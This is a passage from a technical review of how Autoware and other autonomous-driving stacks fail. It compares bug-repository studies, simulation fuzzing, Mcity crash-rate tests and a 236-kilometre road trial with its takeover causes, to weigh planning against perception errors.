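Another bug involved two modules. Perception measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and planning also ignored the car's size. If the planned path passed 80 centimetres from a bollard, a car 1.9 metres wide would hit it, because the car extends 95 centimetres to each side of its centre. A study that assigns every bug to one module would have to choose between the two.

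Planning accounts for 57% of the 30 bugs DriveFuzz found. In the 2020 study, it accounts for 27% of all bugs and 64% of those with driving symptoms. The 64% is the fairer comparison, because simulated drives cannot reveal a wrong installation guide or a build error. The two shares are close, but this is still weak evidence that planning causes most driving failures, because DriveFuzz varies the traffic a great deal, which mainly challenges the planner. SafePlanner and PlanFuzz cannot serve as an independent check, since both look specifically for planning failures.

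Most of the 30 bugs would not have met the repository studies' definition when the paper came out, because developers had confirmed only eight of the Autoware bugs and none of the Behavior Agent bugs.

### Newer simulation tools

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, search more selectively. Their tool, Foresee, calculates where the car could be a moment later, looks for near misses, and tests variations of the drive around them. In CARLA, it found 129% more failures than random testing and was 2.5 times as fast. It found 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and was 1.4 times as fast. The percentages refer to failures, and several failures can come from the same bug.

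*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking that a repaired bug stays repaired. The method identifies the cause of a simulated failure, then uses a language model to suggest variations in the traffic, route and weather that keep the same cause. A repair that works only in the original drive should fail in some of these variations.

Simulation can also reveal causes that are hard to see in the code. In the *Txt2Sce* tests, an Autoware car did not move even though it kept receiving commands. *Txt2Sce* attributes this to the control module combining strong acceleration with sharp steering, which made the front wheels slip.

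### Autoware compared with a careful driver

Some simulated collisions are unavoidable, so a failed test does not always mean that the stack drove badly. Duong Dinh Tran, Takashi Tomita and Toshiaki Aoki of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) therefore compared Autoware with a model of a careful human driver from a Japanese car industry safety standard. According to JAIST's *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware* (2025), Autoware sometimes crashed when the careful driver would not have.

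The team's project page, *Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios*, gives three examples:

| Situation | Autoware's speed | Sensors in use when it crashed |
|---|---|---|
| A car at 10 km/h cuts in 11 metres ahead | 30 km/h | Lidar alone, and lidar with cameras |
| The car ahead swerves around a stopped vehicle 46 metres away | 50 km/h | Lidar alone, and lidar with cameras |
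| The car ahead brakes very hard | 20 km/h | Lidar with cameras |

In the first example, Autoware is 5.6 metres per second faster than the other car. The braking it needs is:

deceleration = speed difference² / (2 × distance) = 5.6² / (2 × 11) ≈ 1.4 metres per second squared

Even if Autoware reacted one second late, it would need to brake at only about 2.8 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, well below full braking. JAIST attributes such collisions largely to Autoware's prediction that other cars would change lanes slowly, which made it brake too late when one moved over quickly.

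Autoware generally did better with lidar alone than with lidar and cameras. The researchers suspect that errors in camera-based detection worsened the combined result. Better training might solve this without a code fix.

### Crash rates at Mcity

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Universe in a simulation of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. The software received the exact positions of other road users, so faulty perception could not cause a crash. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), contained the main result, so the tests predate Autoware 2.0.

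The first part resembled a driving test with 14 skills. Autoware failed a skill if it had a collision in any test case. It passed six, including following another car, stopping at traffic lights and letting people cross at a crosswalk. It failed the other eight:

| Skill | Cases that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Reacting to a person crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Reacting to an oncoming vehicle that enters its lane | 71% |
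| Reacting to a left-turning vehicle | 56% |
| Reacting to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 7% |
| Reacting to a right-turning vehicle | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

Autoware also passed the test for vehicles cutting in, although it had crashed in such situations at JAIST. The two teams used different speeds and distances, and only the JAIST tests included perception. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

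In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic. Serious conflicts are rare in normal traffic, so the other vehicles made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do. The researchers corrected for this by giving the resulting crashes less weight. For example, if a manoeuvre was 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash it caused counted as a thousandth of a crash.

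The crash rate in simulation was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The true gap may be smaller, because the human rate comes from crash records, which omit many minor collisions, while a simulator registers every contact.

The researchers describe three problems in detail:

- The car got stuck in a roundabout after it planned a new path around another vehicle. Autoware's developers fixed this.
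- When it had the right of way, the car did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were in its path.
- The car stopped in the middle of an intersection for a vehicle that was facing a red light, because its prediction ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this as a limitation.

Only the first clearly meets the repository studies' definition of a bug. The others might never appear in such a study, even though they can cause a collision or block an intersection.

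### 236 kilometres on real roads

For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (2026), Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues drove a Volkswagen van running an adapted version of Autoware Universe 0.41.1 near Munich. The van made 26 trips over four days in September 2025, on a route of up to 9.9 kilometres with city streets, country roads and a stretch of motorway.

A safety driver or remote operator took over 30 times in 236 kilometres. That is 0.127 takeovers per kilometre, or one every 7.9 kilometres.

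| Main cause | Takeovers | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 40% | The stack lost track of an object (8) or misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% | The van got stuck behind parked vehicles (6) or did not allow for hidden traffic (2) |
| Human | 6 | 20% | The safety driver took over unnecessarily |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% | The connection to the vehicle's controls failed |
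| Localization | 1 | 3.3% | The estimated position drifted by about 2 metres |

The researchers used five severity levels. The most serious is a critical safety failure, in which an accident would have been very likely without a takeover. The others are a fault from which the system would probably have recovered, a traffic violation without immediate danger, a deadlock in which the car stops safely but cannot continue, and an unnecessary takeover.

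At least three takeovers were critical. The van lost its connection to the controls twice while steering, and almost left the road. The third critical takeover followed the localization error on the motorway. At least eight takeovers resulted from deadlocks, three prevented traffic violations at red lights, and six were unnecessary. The remaining ten involved hidden traffic or objects that the stack lost track of. In one, the stack lost track of a bus directly ahead and started to accelerate towards it.

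The traffic-light errors show how a good success rate can still cause frequent problems. The van passed 312 of 316 lights without a takeover, or 98.7%. On a trip with 13 lights, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.987^13 ≈ 0.15

At that rate, about one trip in seven would need a takeover because of a traffic light.

The takeover rate on the road and the crash rate in the Mcity simulation measure different things, since most takeovers did not prevent a crash. Seegert and colleagues nevertheless infer a gap between simulation and reality from the much higher takeover rate. Over 236 kilometres, the Mcity rate would produce about 0.4 crashes, compared with at least three critical takeovers on the road. Part of this smaller gap is due to the test design, because hardware failures and perception errors could not occur in the Mcity simulation.

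### Planning and perception compared

| Evidence | Planning | Perception | Planning cases per perception case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bugs in 2020, both stacks | 135 | 83 | 1.6 |
| Those with driving symptoms | 90 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Fixed bugs in 2020, Autoware only | 42 | 53 | 0.8 |
| Fixes linked to algorithms in 2025, both stacks | 286 | 39 | 7.3 |
| DriveFuzz, Autoware only | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Road trial, Autoware | 8 | 12 | 0.7 |

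The road trial is better compared with the driving symptoms in the repository data, where planning bugs dominate. It seems to match the Autoware bugs of 2020, but the match is misleading because many of those perception bugs crashed the software or stopped it from building, while every takeover in the trial happened in a moving or waiting car.

Chance explains some of the difference. The sample has only 30 takeovers, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 25% to 58% for perception's share and 14% to 44% for planning's. Perception may not really cause more takeovers than planning, but a ratio of seven planning failures to one perception failure is very unlikely.

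A more important reason is probably that developers can fix many perception failures, such as a lost bus or a misread traffic light, by retraining a neural network, and a search for bug fixes can miss such retraining. The team had retrained the object detector and trained the traffic-light classifier for this trial, so some of the errors may not occur in the standard version of Autoware.

Planning failures can also be missing from the repository studies. The van got stuck because Autoware could not tell a parked car from one waiting in a queue. Developers might treat a fix for this as a new feature, and Chen and colleagues excluded new features from their sample. Autoware also had a prototype module for hidden pedestrians, but it did not cover hidden vehicles, and the team had switched it off.

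The studies also use different units, takeovers in the trial and repairs in the repositories. A single repair could prevent six takeovers behind parked vehicles, while ten repaired planning bugs might cause no takeovers on a 9.9-kilometre route if they affect only rare manoeuvres.

Finally, if developers concentrate on repairing planning bugs, the number of planning fixes grows while planning failures on the road become less common. A module with many fixed bugs may therefore have improved a great deal, and the number of fixes alone does not measure how often it still fails.
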